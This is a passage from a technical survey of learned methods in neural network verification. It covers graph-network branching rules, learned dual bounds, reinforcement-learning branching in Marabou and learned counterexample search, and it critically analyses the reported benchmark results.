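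Each example still took about 200 seconds to produce, so ten thousand would take 2 million seconds, or 23 days on one machine. The GNN saved an average of 272 seconds on easy properties and 1,551 on hard ones, so a user would have to verify about 7,400 easy properties or 1,300 hard ones to save as much time as the examples took to produce. This estimate is rough, partly because the 2021 version gives a figure for one-time training that is inconsistent with 200 seconds per example.

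The sampling also lowers the quality of the training data. A good split with a low BaBSR score gets into the data only by chance. The examples also come from searches guided by a different rule, whereas in use the GNN's own choices determine which cases it has to handle. If those cases differ from the training examples, the GNN may handle them poorly.

The GNN does not have to predict m_v itself, since the verifier only needs to know which neuron to split. Lu and Kumar sorted the candidates for each case into groups by m_v and trained the GNN to rank the groups correctly. If neuron v is in a better group than neuron w, and their scores are s_v and s_w, the penalty for the pair is

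max(0, 1 − (s_v − s_w)).

This is a hinge loss, which is zero once the better neuron's score leads by at least 1. If the better neuron scores 2.0 and the other 1.4, the order is right but the lead is too small, so the penalty is 0.4. If the scores are swapped, the penalty is 1.6. The loss for a case is the average over all pairs from different groups.

The loss does not penalize either ordering of two neurons in the same group. If three candidates have m_v of 0.72, 0.70 and 0.10, the GNN can rank either of the first two highest and use its capacity to rank the third below them. That seems a sensible way to use limited data, but Cheng and Basu's worst cases depend on such near-ties, which this kind of loss does not train the GNN to resolve.

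### A fallback and learning during the run

In verification, the harm from a bad split compounds. Both halves remain difficult, and their features usually resemble those of the original case, so a GNN that chose badly once will probably choose badly again in each half.

Lu and Kumar therefore added a fail-safe. After the GNN chooses a split, the verifier computes bounds for the two halves, which it has to do anyway, and calculates m_v. If m_v is below 0.2, the verifier instead uses a split chosen by a fast hand-designed heuristic. For a case with L = −10, this happens when the two bounds rise by less than 2 on average. The fail-safe is meant to move the search to cases that look different enough for the GNN to recover.

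Each of these failures also shows that the GNN ranked two neurons wrongly for the current property. In online fine-tuning, the verifier takes one small gradient step that raises the score of the heuristic's choice and lowers the score of the GNN's. A term in the loss gives more weight to cases where the heuristic's split was much better. The verifier then continues on the same property with the adjusted GNN.

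The experiments therefore measure a hybrid of a GNN and a hand-designed fallback rule. Lu and Kumar did not compare it with a version of BaBSR that also checks its own split and tries another if the improvement is too small, so some of the gain could come from the checking. The NeuroCore experiment with random scores showed how much of an apparent gain can come from the procedure around a network. Running a similar control here would have taken little compute.

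### Results on CIFAR-10

The main test used a classifier called Base, with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 3,172 ReLUs. For each property, the task was to determine whether a small change to a CIFAR-10 photograph could make one particular wrong label score higher than the correct one. According to Xu and colleagues, a property counted as easy if BaBSR solved it within 800 seconds, medium if it took between 800 and 2,400 seconds, and hard if it took longer. There were 467 easy, 773 medium and 426 hard properties. Both methods computed their bounds with Gurobi and had a one-hour limit per property.

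On the easy properties, the GNN cut the average time from 545 to 273 seconds and the average number of branches from 579 to 286. On the hard properties, it cut the time from 3,128 to 1,577 seconds and the share of timeouts from 41% to 22%, solving about 80 more properties.

On the easy set, the GNN reduced solving time and the number of branches by the same proportion. BaBSR took 0.94 seconds per branch and the GNN took 0.95, so running the network added almost no time per branch, unlike in SAT solving.

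Some of the GNN's advantage on the hard set may come from how the set was chosen, because BaBSR's running time determined which properties were included. Suppose two equally good rules are run on two properties. The first rule takes 3,000 seconds on one property and 1,000 on the other, and the second rule does the reverse. If only properties on which the first rule took more than 2,400 seconds count as hard, the second rule looks three times faster. The one-hour limit has the opposite effect and makes the GNN's advantage look smaller, because BaBSR would have needed more than an hour on the 41% of hard properties that it did not finish.

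The easy set includes only properties on which BaBSR took at most 800 seconds, which biases the comparison against the GNN, since the GNN could take the full hour. The GNN still needed only half as much time as BaBSR on average. The easy properties are therefore better evidence than the hard ones that the GNN makes better splits than BaBSR, even if the timeout results are more impressive on the hard ones.

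Online fine-tuning brought a small further improvement. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) left it out when they retrained the GNN for their experiments in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, citing its modest effect.

### Transfer to larger classifiers

The GNN learned mostly from properties that BaBSR could solve quickly, so its results on the medium and hard sets show some ability to generalise. Lu and Kumar also ran it on two larger classifiers, Wide and Deep, without training it on them. Wide has the same layers as Base but twice as many filters, giving it 6,244 ReLUs. Deep has two more convolutional layers than Base and 6,756 ReLUs. (Xu and colleagues print 3,756 for Deep, but the sizes of its layers add up to 6,756.) The GNN did about as well on both as it had on Base.

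This is useful because strong branching gets slower as the classifier grows, and training the graph network on a small one avoids most of that extra time. But the larger classifiers have only about twice as many ReLUs as Base. They also share its images, training method and much of its design, including the final hidden layer of 100 neurons.

A GNN trained on CIFAR-10 classifiers did not transfer to classifiers of handwritten digits. The digit problems are easier for a verifier, so difficulty is unlikely to be the cause. A more plausible cause is that the features are raw bounds and solution values, whose typical sizes depend on the data and on how the classifier was trained. Whatever the cause, someone with a new kind of classifier would have to generate new training examples.

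All three CIFAR-10 classifiers were also unusually easy to verify. They were trained with Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's robust method, which makes a classifier do well on a provable worst-case bound and tends to leave fewer neurons unstable. An ordinary classifier of the same size can have far more unstable neurons at the same ε. Lu and Kumar had a good reason to use small networks, since each linear program takes much longer to solve on a large one and comparing branching rules requires searches with many branches. But their results don't show how the GNN would perform on a classifier whose first bounds are very loose.

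### The same GNN with faster bounds

If bounding a case takes about half a second, a GNN call takes almost no time by comparison, and every branch it avoids saves about a second. Faster bounds reduce that saving. De Palma and colleagues, including Kumar, tested how much of the advantage remains. They replaced Gurobi with their own bounding method, Proximal, which runs on a graphics processor and bounds hundreds of cases at once, and retrained the GNN for it. The table compares the retrained GNN with BaBSR's rule on 100 properties per classifier, again with a one-hour limit. A timeout counts as an hour in the average time.

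| Classifier | BaBSR's rule: seconds / cases / timeouts | GNN: seconds / cases / timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 823 / 146,700 / 20% | 634 / 92,904 / 14% |
| Wide | 524 / 67,496 / 11% | 275 / 25,337 / 6% |
| Deep | 234 / 15,443 / 4% | 88 / 3,959 / 1% |

The GNN still performs best on all three, reducing the number of cases by 37% to 74%. De Palma and colleagues report that branching took negligible time with every rule they tried, so the GNN was fast enough even for this verifier.

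The running times are weaker evidence of better splits. On Base, the 20 timeouts with BaBSR's rule account for 720 seconds of its 823-second average, and the GNN's 14 timeouts account for 504 of its 634. The whole improvement comes from six fewer timeouts, and the GNN was no faster on average on the properties it solved. On Deep, a difference of three timeouts accounts for 108 of the 146 seconds saved. With only 100 properties per classifier, a few difficult searches can change these averages substantially. The fall in the number of cases is more reliable evidence, although timeouts distort that figure too.

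Computing the bounds faster gave a larger gain. With BaBSR's rule throughout, switching from Gurobi to Proximal cut the average time from 1,352 to 809 seconds on Base, from 1,237 to 499 on Wide and from 783 to 207 on Deep. Proximal's bounds are slightly looser, so the search on Base examined 24 times as many cases, but it examined them fast enough to take less time overall. Part of the difference is due to hardware, since Gurobi ran on six processor cores and Proximal on a graphics processor. In the extended version of Lu and Kumar's paper, BaBSR with fast bounds from a graphics processor similarly beat learned branching with Gurobi. Anyone choosing between the two improvements at the time would have done better to speed up the bounds first.

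The experiment with Proximal also shows how closely the GNN depends on the verifier. De Palma and colleagues had to retrain it for the new bounding method. They also computed an extra upper bound for every case, mainly to give the GNN as much dual information as possible. Verifiers that rely on bound propagation lack the primal solutions that Lu and Kumar's GNN takes as features, so the GNN would need different inputs as well as retraining.

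### The OVAL benchmark

Lu and Kumar's properties have stayed in use longer than their GNN. To test branching rules, they needed properties that take many splits but not too many to finish. If ε is very small, most neurons are stable and the first bounds settle the property. If ε is very large, a counterexample is easy to find. They therefore ran a binary search over ε for each photograph, using BaBSR to find a value between these extremes. They kept the properties that BaBSR proved and those on which it ran out of time, so the tests are about proving robustness and give little evidence of how fast the GNN leads to a counterexample.

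The code release, *GNN branching*, includes these properties, with those for Base sorted into easy, medium and hard. It comes from OVAL, the University of Oxford research group behind this work. Xu and colleagues used the properties to test their verifier. De Palma and colleagues selected 100 for each classifier and named the set OVAL. The 2020 verification competition also used this set.

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes a successor, OVAL21, with the same three classifier designs. The organisers drew ten photographs per classifier at random and again set each ε by binary search. The property became stricter, requiring that no wrong label overtake the correct one. The time limit was 720 seconds. The report gives the classifiers' training radius as 2/255, while the 2021 version of Lu and Kumar's paper gives 8/255 for theirs.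 *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) used OVAL21 again, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) still tests on larger sets of properties for the three classifiers.

De Palma and colleagues consider the set an effective testing ground because it leaves out properties that every method solves immediately or that no method can solve. This makes it suitable for comparing branching rules, but it overstates how much a better rule would help on an ordinary mix of problems, many of which need no branching. The properties are also hard specifically for BaBSR with the bounds available in 2019. The full verifier that De Palma and colleagues built took an average of 10.5 seconds on Deep, with no timeouts, so a better branching rule could do little to improve results on that classifier.

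That verifier branches with FSB instead of the GNN. FSB is a hand-designed rule that needs no training, and De Palma and colleagues found it at least as good as the GNN on these properties. OVAL's public verification code offers FSB and BaBSR's rule for splitting neurons, but its documentation lists the learned method as "not included in the framework".

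## Experiments on learned bounds, abstractions and counterexample search

A verifier that solves linear programs spends most of its time on bounds. Lu and Kumar's branching network took 0.02 seconds to choose a split on Base and 0.08 on Deep, while each linear program took about 1.1 and 9.6 seconds respectively. In *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification*, Florian Jaeckle, Jingyue Lu and M. Pawan Kumar therefore trained a second GNN to help compute the bounds. A bad split only slows the verifier, but an invalid bound can make it unsound, so the GNN outputs numbers from which ordinary code computes a bound that is valid however poor the numbers are.

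### Why any prediction gives a valid bound

Divide the constraints of the relaxed problem into two groups. The easy ones concern a single layer or neuron at a time, and V is the set of points v that satisfy them. The rest are linking equations, g(v) = 0, which tie the layers together. Let c(v) be the network's output at v. For any list of numbers ρ, called multipliers or dual variables, define

q(ρ) = the minimum over v in V of c(v) + ρ·g(v).

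Suppose the full linear program has its minimum p at the point v*. This point satisfies the linking equations, so g(v*) = 0 and the expression equals p there, whatever ρ is. Since v* is also in V, the minimum over V, q(ρ), is at most p. This is called weak duality. The relaxation allows every output the real network can produce, so p is at most the network's lowest output.

A network with two neurons illustrates this. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

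f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

whose lowest value is 0.5. Call the two pre-activations z1 and z2 and the two outputs y1 and y2. The linking equation is z1 + z2 = 0. The objective pushes the outputs up, so only the upper edges of the triangles matter, and the linear program is

minimize 1.5 − y1 − y2
subject to y1 ≤ (z1 + 1)/2, y2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2, z1 and z2 between −1 and 1, and z1 + z2 = 0.

Adding the first two constraints gives y1 + y2 ≤ 1, so p = 0.5. To get the dual bound, drop the linking equation and add ρ(z1 + z2) to the objective. Each neuron can now take its own worst value, and the minimum works out to

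q(ρ) = 0.5 − 2|ρ − 0.5|.

A perfect prediction, ρ = 0.5, gives the bound 0.5. A prediction of 0.4 gives 0.3, which still proves f ≥ 0, as does any ρ from 0.25 to 0.75. A prediction as far off as ρ = 10 gives −18.5, which is a valid bound but too low to prove f ≥ 0.

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) used this property to verify networks without any learned component. The method improves the multipliers step by step and gives a valid bound whenever it stops. For ReLU networks, the best multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with triangles. The bound's validity still depends on the code computing the minimum over V correctly, but this is easy because the problem splits into small pieces with known solutions.

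Predicted multipliers for equations need no repair because they can be any number, but multipliers for inequalities must have the right sign, and some duals have further constraints. *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (2024) handles these constraints by moving the network's prediction to a nearby permitted point and then calculating the remaining dual variables from it.

### Learned bounds

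In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) were the first to try predicting multipliers for network verification. They trained an image classifier together with a "verifier" network that outputs all the multipliers in one pass, mainly to make the classifier easier to verify. Compared with setting every multiplier to zero, which amounts to propagating simple intervals, the best learned version lowered the provable upper bound on the error rate under attack from 5.00% to 4.44% on handwritten digits and from 72.21% to 70.79% on CIFAR-10. Each version had its own classifier, so these small gains combine the effects of tighter bounds and of classifiers that were easier to verify.

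Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar's GNN instead improves the multipliers over many steps, much like the standard method of supergradient ascent. In the example, when ρ = 0, the minimum over V is at z1 = z2 = 1, so the linking equation is off by 2. Supergradient ascent moves ρ in proportion to this error. With a step size of 0.2, ρ becomes 0.4 and the bound rises from −0.5 to 0.3.

For a real classifier, the dual problem has two copies of each hidden neuron's pre-activation, one for the layer before and one for the layer after, and the linking equations require the copies to agree. The GNN has a node for each multiplier. Each node's features are the multiplier's current value, the two copies and the difference between them. After one forward and one backward sweep, the GNN outputs a direction in which to move all the multipliers. It can reproduce supergradient ascent exactly, so it is at least as expressive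 as that standard method. The verifier runs the GNN for 100 steps, compared with 500 for supergradient ascent.

Training does not need optimal multipliers as labels. Every value of q is a valid bound and higher is better, so the loss is the negative of q, summed over the 100 steps with slightly less weight on later ones. A training case stops contributing to the loss once the GNN's final bound beats that of supergradient ascent by a small margin, which prevents a few easy cases from dominating.

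The training cases came from branch and bound on 100 easy properties of Base. The researchers ran the search first with supergradient ascent, then twice more with the partly trained GNN, adding new cases each time. The GNN thus learned from some cases produced with its own bounds, unlike the branching GNN, whose examples came from searches guided by other rules. Data generation and training together took 72 hours.

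The GNN is not guaranteed to converge, so if the new bound does not improve on the parent case's bound by a set amount, the verifier switches to supergradient ascent for that case and all its descendants.

The table separates the effects of learned bounds and learned branching. All three versions ran on one GPU and four CPU cores with a one-hour time limit. Timeouts count as one hour in the averages.

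| Branching and bounds | Base: seconds / cases / timeouts | Wide: seconds / cases / timeouts | Deep: seconds / cases / timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR's rule, supergradient ascent | 277 / 8,654 / 4.5% | 624 / 8,886 / 12.9% | 242 / 3,314 / 4.0% |
| BaBSR's rule, learned bounds | 220 / 6,427 / 2.9% | 514 / 5,274 / 10.2% | 215 / 2,784 / 2.8% |
| Learned branching, learned bounds | 131 / 3,732 / 1.5% | 269 / 2,986 / 5.0% | 76 / 1,355 / 0.4% |

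Learned bounds cut the average time by 21% on Base, 18% on Wide and 11% on Deep. Adding learned branching cut the remaining time by 40%, 48% and 65%, so most of the combined gain came from branching. Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar did not test learned branching with supergradient ascent, so their results don't show how much the learned bounds still add when the splits are good.

The gain from learned bounds also comes mostly from the hardest searches. The median time fell only from 71 to 64 seconds on Base, from 95 to 92 on Wide and from 63 to 55 on Deep. Differences this small can depend on settings such as batch size, which the paper reports inconsistently. The main text lists batches of up to 1,600 cases for supergradient ascent and 200 for the GNN, but an appendix lists 300 for both. Larger batches make better use of the graphics processor, so supergradient ascent would be at a disadvantage if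 its batches were limited to 300 cases rather than 1,600.

The combined system was faster on average than ERAN, a separate verifier, on all three classifiers, with about 100 properties tested per classifier. However, on the Base classifier it timed out on 8% of the properties, compared with 5% for ERAN.

Like the branching tests, these experiments concern only proving that properties hold. A lower bound cannot show that a property is false, but better bounds could help disprove one indirectly by more quickly closing cases that contain no violation.

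### Slopes, warm starts and cuts in recent work

A network could also predict the slopes used in bound propagation, and the verifier could clip them to the valid range. Recent verifiers calculate the slopes instead. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes tuning them by gradient steps, separately for each problem. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) starts from slopes that keep the area of each relaxation small, then refines them in the same way. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), each gradient step requires a full backward pass, so a good learned starting point, or warm start, could save time.

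Other fields already use such predictions. *Learning Valid Dual Bounds in Constraint Programming* (2024) trains a GNN to predict multipliers for combinatorial problems, which greatly reduces the number of improvement steps that follow. *Neural Dual Bounds* (2026) does something similar for finding the most probable state of a probabilistic model, again with bounds that are valid by construction. Neither result shows that a prediction would save time in a neural network verifier, where gradient steps on a graphics processor are already fast.

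Cuts are harder to learn safely than slopes. Clipping a slope makes it valid, but an arbitrary inequality has no such simple repair, and one that excludes a real violation could lead to a false proof. A model can safely rank cuts that other code has shown to be valid. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) obtains valid cuts without a trained model, from cases that the search has already closed. For example, if the verifier has proved the property wherever neurons 1 and 2 are both active, any violation must have at least one of them inactive. If a1 and a2 are 1 when their neurons are active and 0 otherwise, this gives the cut a1 + a2 ≤ 1, which tightens the bounds in the rest of the search. The method resembles clause learning in a SAT solver, and it too mainly speeds up proving.

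### Charon: learning which abstraction to use

A verifier can also choose between several kinds of relaxation. In *Optimization and Abstraction*, Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to make this choice in their verifier, Charon. Charon uses abstract interpretation, which passes a simple shape containing all possible values through the network layer by layer. The shape can be a box, with a separate interval for each neuron, or a zonotope, which also records how neurons depend on one another. If two neurons both equal an input x between 0 and 1, a box allows their difference to be anything from −1 to 1, while a zonotope gives exactly 0. Charon can also use several shapes at once, which is more precise but slower.

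For each input region, Charon proceeds as follows:

1. It searches for a counterexample by gradient steps and keeps the best point it finds, x*.
2. If x* is not a violation, the policy chooses boxes or zonotopes and how many to use, and Charon tries to prove the property.
3. If the proof fails, the policy chooses where to cut the region in two, and Charon repeats the process on both parts.

The policy takes four numbers as input: how close x* comes to a violation, how far it lies from the centre of the region, how steep the network is there, and the region's average width. It multiplies them by a small table of learned weights to get two values for the choice of shape and three for the cut. The cut splits the range of either the widest input or the most influential one, at a point between the centre and x*. Charon moves any cut that would fall on the region's edge, to prevent the endless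 thin slices that can keep such a search from finishing.

Small changes to the weights can abruptly change which shape the policy picks, so gradient training does not work well. Anderson and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, which uses a model of earlier scores to pick the next weights to try, much as SMAC does for solver settings. The score was the total time on 12 training properties, with each failure counted as twice the 700-second limit, as in PAR-2. They trained the policy on properties of a collision-avoidance network and tested it on image classifiers, so it had to work on networks quite different from the one used in training.

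On 585 robustness problems, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, a verifier with hand-written rules for refining its bounds, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. It disproved 123 properties, while Reluplex disproved one and ReluVal none. Those disproofs are mainly evidence for the gradient search, which is not learned. To guarantee that the search ends, Charon also accepts a point as a counterexample if it comes within a small margin δ of violating the property, so a user should run the network on the point to confirm the violation.

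To measure the effect of learning, Anderson and colleagues compared Charon with ReluVal only on properties that hold. ReluVal solved between 35% and 70% of the properties that Charon proved, depending on the network. But the two programs also use different shapes, and Charon's policy gets information from the counterexample search that ReluVal does not have. Anderson and colleagues did not test a version of Charon with fixed or random weights, which would have isolated the effect of learning. Charon is therefore strong evidence for combining proof with counterexample search, but only weak evidence that the learned policy speeds up proving. Its learned rule for splitting inputs appeared several months before Lu and Kumar published theirs for splitting neurons.

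### Learned counterexample search

The usual way to look for a counterexample is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the region, repeatedly changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that most favours the wrong label, and moves the result back into the region if it leaves. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks* (Jaeckle and Kumar, 2021) replaced the gradient direction with one from a GNN called AdvGNN. Its inputs are the gradient, bounds on every neuron, and information from a relaxed version of the problem. Training again needs no labels, because the loss is how far the wrong label's score remains behind the correct label's, summed over 40 steps.

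One run of the classifier is enough to check any image that AdvGNN proposes. If AdvGNN finds nothing, the property remains undecided.

For the tests, Jaeckle and Kumar chose an ε for each CIFAR-10 image so that counterexamples existed but were rare. The table gives each attack's average time and the share of images on which it found no counterexample within 100 seconds. MI-FGSM+ is a variant of PGD in which each step keeps some of the previous step's direction.

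| Attack | Base: seconds / failures | Wide: seconds / failures | Deep: seconds / failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.4 / 83.0% | 80.4 / 75.4% | 84.3 / 80.5% |
| MI-FGSM+ | 40.4 / 27.1% | 31.1 / 20.5% | 60.6 / 47.9% |
| AdvGNN | 13.5 / 9.4% | 24.1 / 18.5% | 51.7 / 43.2% |

AdvGNN was trained on Base, where it took 67% less time than MI-FGSM+. It took only 23% less time on Wide, which it was not trained on, and 15% less on Deep, even after 15 minutes of extra training on that network. The comparison with PGD is less informative because the researchers had used a long PGD search to find the smallest ε at which PGD still succeeded, so every test image is near the limit of what that attack can do. When they raised each ε by 0.001, all the attacks did much better, but AdvGNN still came first on all three networks.

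These results show faster disproof on problems where a counterexample is known to exist. In practice, a verifier has to run without that information, and if the property is true, all the time spent on attacks is wasted. Jaeckle and Kumar left the task of building AdvGNN into a complete verifier for future work. Such a verifier would already have computed many of the bounds that AdvGNN needs, but it would also need a rule for how long to search in each open case before splitting it again.

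## Experiments on learning to branch from a verifier's own runs

Every finished search leaves a record of which splits closed a case quickly and which led to thousands more splits. Verifiers normally discard this record, even when the next query (a property to check on a network) concerns the same network. Swisa and Katz used it to train a branching rule inside Marabou by reinforcement learning. The training signal comes from the outcomes of Marabou's own splits, so the method doesn't need the slow strong-branching labels that Lu and Kumar's GNN required.

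### States, actions and penalties

At each step the model, called an agent, chooses an action based on a state that describes one open case of the search. For every ReLU, the state lists the lower and upper bounds l and u, the phase if known, and three scores that existing heuristics use: the ReLU's error in the relaxed solution, its BaBSR score and its polarity. Polarity is (l + u)/(u − l), which is 0 when the bounds are symmetric around zero and 0.8 when they are −1 and 9. The polarity heuristic splits the ReLU with polarity closest to 0. The state also includes the number of ReLUs with undecided phases, the depth of the case in the search tree and the number of splits so far.

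An action selects an undecided ReLU and one of its two phases. The verifier still has to rule out the other phase before it can report a proof, so a bad action only wastes time.

Swisa and Katz first gave a penalty of 1 for every split, much like the fixed penalty in Graph-Q-SAT, but this guided the agent too weakly. They then based the penalty on the amount of work that a split leads to. If k ReLUs are undecided before the split, the subtree that starts there can contain at most 2^k − 1 splits. Once the verifier has finished with the subtree, the agent receives the penalty

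(actual number of splits in the subtree) / (2^k − 1).

With k = 5, the largest possible subtree has 31 splits. If the verifier needs only 4, the penalty is 4/31, or about 0.13. If it needs all 31, the penalty is 1.

Swisa and Katz divide each subtree's size by the largest possible size so that penalties are comparable at different depths. But this also makes the penalty for almost every large subtree close to zero. With k = 40, the maximum is about 1.1 trillion splits, so a subtree of 1,000 splits gets a penalty of about 10⁻⁹ and one of a million splits gets about 10⁻⁶, even though the second takes a thousand times as much work. The agent probably learns most from cases with few undecided ReLUs, near the bottom of the tree. Swisa and Katz plan to try a reward that takes running time into account.

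From these penalties, a neural network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

r + 0.9 × Q′(s′, a*),

where r is the reward (minus the penalty), s′ is the next state and a* is the action that Q ranks highest there. Q′ is a second copy of the network. With a single copy, the estimates tend to be too optimistic, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Using one copy to choose the action and another to value it reduces this error.

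### Learning from existing heuristics

Training from scratch did not work. Good sequences of splits are rare, and an agent exploring without guidance used a lot of computation without making the verifier faster.

Swisa and Katz therefore started with demonstrations. They ran Marabou with existing heuristics, recorded the splits and their outcomes, and trained the agent on these records with a two-part loss. One part is the usual error in the agent's Q-values. The other, like Lu and Kumar's ranking loss, penalizes the agent unless it rates the demonstrated action above every alternative by a set margin.

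In the second phase, the agent learns mainly from its own splits. It chooses at random at first and gradually relies more on its estimates, while the weight on imitation falls. This lets it depart from the heuristics where another split works better. The first phase lasted 5,000 splitting steps and the second 40,000, and together they took about two hours.

Marabou, not the agent, chooses the first three splits on every path. It uses pseudo-impact, a heuristic that estimates during the run how much each ReLU matters. The comparison is fair because all the rules share this start, but it doesn't test them on these early splits, which affect the most cases.

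### Results on collision-avoidance networks

Swisa and Katz tested the agent on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in two setups. In the first, they checked four safety properties on each of 45 networks. In the second, they checked whether one network's advice stays the same within a distance δ of a given input, for 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.08, 0.09 and 0.1. They trained a separate agent for each setup on about 5% of the queries. Each run had one processor and a one-hour limit, and timeouts count as an hour in the averages. An iteration is one pass through Marabou's main loop.

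| Rule after the first three splits | Safety, 170 queries: solved / seconds / iterations | Robustness, 2,970 queries: solved / seconds / iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 147 / 693 / 839,000 | 2,848 / 328 / 236,000 |
| Polarity | 143 / 771 / 795,000 | 2,826 / 349 / 223,000 |
| BaBSR | 145 / 776 / 779,000 | 2,794 / 377 / 266,000 |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 / 1,347 / 1,184,000 | 2,407 / 750 / 733,000 |

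The agent solved the most queries in both setups and cut the average time by 5.9% to 56.2%. The largest reduction was relative to pseudo-impact, by far the weakest rule in this test. The reduction relative to Polarity, which needs only each neuron's two bounds, was 10.2% on the safety queries and 5.9% on the robustness queries.

Swisa and Katz also claim in their abstract that the agent substantially reduces iterations. It did so compared with pseudo-impact, but it used over 5% more iterations than Polarity in both setups and about 8% more than BaBSR on the safety queries. It took less time than Polarity because its iterations were shorter, at about 0.83 milliseconds against 0.97 on the safety queries. These figures do not show whether the agent's search trees were smaller, because an iteration is not the same as a split.

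The agent's time saving over Polarity comes entirely from having fewer timeouts. On the safety queries, it had four fewer, which at one hour each add up to 14,400 seconds, more than the total saving of about 13,400 seconds. Each rule averaged just under four minutes on the queries it solved. The agent therefore gains by finishing a few more hard queries within the hour. This agrees with Swisa and Katz's observation that it closely follows the best heuristic on easy queries and outperforms it on hard ones.

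Four extra queries out of 170 is a small margin, and with only one trained agent per setup, it is unclear how much retraining would change the result. The robustness test is larger, but its training and test queries may overlap, since setting aside 5% of 3,000 queries would leave 2,850 and the results cover 2,970.

The choice of networks also limits the result. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so splitting input ranges is a natural alternative, but the comparison omits it. Swisa and Katz leave transfer to networks of other shapes for future work, though Lu and Kumar's GNN already allows it. They also say the agent keeps refining its policy during each run, which resembles Lu and Kumar's online fine-tuning, but they do not measure how much this helps.

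### How many queries repay the training

The agent saved about 79 seconds per safety query and 21 per robustness query compared with Polarity, so it takes roughly 92 safety queries or 351 robustness queries to recover the two hours (7,200 seconds) of training. Compared with BaBSR, it takes about 87 safety queries or 150 robustness queries.

Both test sets were large enough for the agent to save more time than its training took. On the 170 safety queries, it saved 3.7 hours in total, or 1.7 hours after subtracting the training time. Lu and Kumar's GNN would need well over a thousand properties just to make up the time spent generating its training examples. The agent is therefore practical for an engineer who expects to run hundreds of similar queries, but not for someone with a dozen.

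The number of queries needed to offset the training time depends on the time limit. The savings come from avoided timeouts, so a ten-minute limit would cap each saving at ten minutes and could make that number much larger. The calculation also excludes the work of finding a reward and training settings that succeed.

### Carrying over facts instead of a policy

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) also speeds up related queries in Marabou, but without any training. When Marabou closes a case, the modified version records the combination of phases it has ruled out, much as a SAT solver records a learned clause. Suppose Marabou has shown that no violation within a distance of 0.1 has neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive. Every input within 0.05 also lies within 0.1, so a later query with the smaller distance can skip that combination.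 Unlike a bad split, reusing a conflict from the smaller distance at the larger one could produce a false proof, because the larger region may contain violations that the smaller one does not.

Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest safe distance around each of 1,000 digit images. Reusing conflicts increased the number of completed searches from 160 to 185 and cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds. On 491 queries about a spacecraft controller, which Marabou solved by splitting input ranges, reuse cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. The 491 exclude 189 queries that needed no splitting and so could not benefit. In a third test, they searched for small sets of pixels that are enough to determine a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Reuse made these sets only slightly smaller, reducing the average from 849 pixels to 844.

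This method suits the robustness queries in Swisa and Katz's test. Conflicts found at δ = 0.1 remain valid at 0.09 and 0.08 around the same input, so a verifier could start with the largest δ and save work on the other two. It could use the trained agent to choose splits at the same time.

### Pseudo-impact: learning within one run

Pseudo-impact adapts during a single query and needs no data from earlier ones. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, based it on a measure of how far a relaxed solution is from satisfying the exact ReLU constraints. For a ReLU with input z and output y, the error is the smaller of y and y − z. If z = −1 and y = 2, the error is 2. If the errors across all ReLUs sum to zero, the solution is a real counterexample.

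To reduce the total, Marabou assigns a phase to every ReLU, which makes the total a linear function, and minimizes it with a linear program. It then flips the phase of one random ReLU and solves again. It keeps the flip if the total falls, and sometimes if it rises, which helps it escape dead ends. Either way, the size of the change indicates how much that ReLU matters. Each ReLU's score is a running average of these changes, like the one in learning-rate branching, with half the weight on the latest change.

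When Marabou has to branch, it splits the ReLU with the highest score. All scores start at zero and are unreliable early on, so Marabou follows a fixed order for the first few levels of the tree.

Wu and colleagues tested the pseudo-impact rule on 990 queries with a one-hour limit. Marabou solved 730 with it and 711 with an older rule that estimates how many bounds a split would tighten. The search for low-error solutions contributed far more than the change of rule. Without that search, Marabou solved 463 queries with the older rule.

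How well pseudo-impact works depends heavily on the network. Davis and colleagues compared it with BaBSR on digit classifiers. On a network with two layers of 256 neurons, pseudo-impact solved 405 of 500 queries and BaBSR solved 370. On a network with 20 layers of 20 neurons, pseudo-impact solved 130 and BaBSR solved 183. This variation supports Swisa and Katz's argument that nobody can know the best fixed rule in advance. It also makes the 56.2% reduction weak evidence of how large the agent's advantage would be on networks that suit pseudo-impact better.

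### Choosing which case to explore next

A verifier can also adapt the order in which it explores open cases, without changing how it splits them. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, score each open case by how likely it seems to contain a violation:

score = λ × depth/K + (1 − λ) × bound/(lowest bound),

where K is the number of ReLUs and λ is 0.5 by default. A very negative bound suggests a violation. So does a negative bound deep in the tree, where the relaxation is tighter and false alarms are less likely. In practice the bound dominates. With 3,172 ReLUs, ten extra levels of depth add less than 0.002 to the score.

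Following the highest score every time could trap the search in an unpromising part of the tree, so Fukuda and colleagues add a bonus for branches that the verifier has explored less:

0.2 × √(2 ln(cases in the parent's subtree) / (cases in the branch)).

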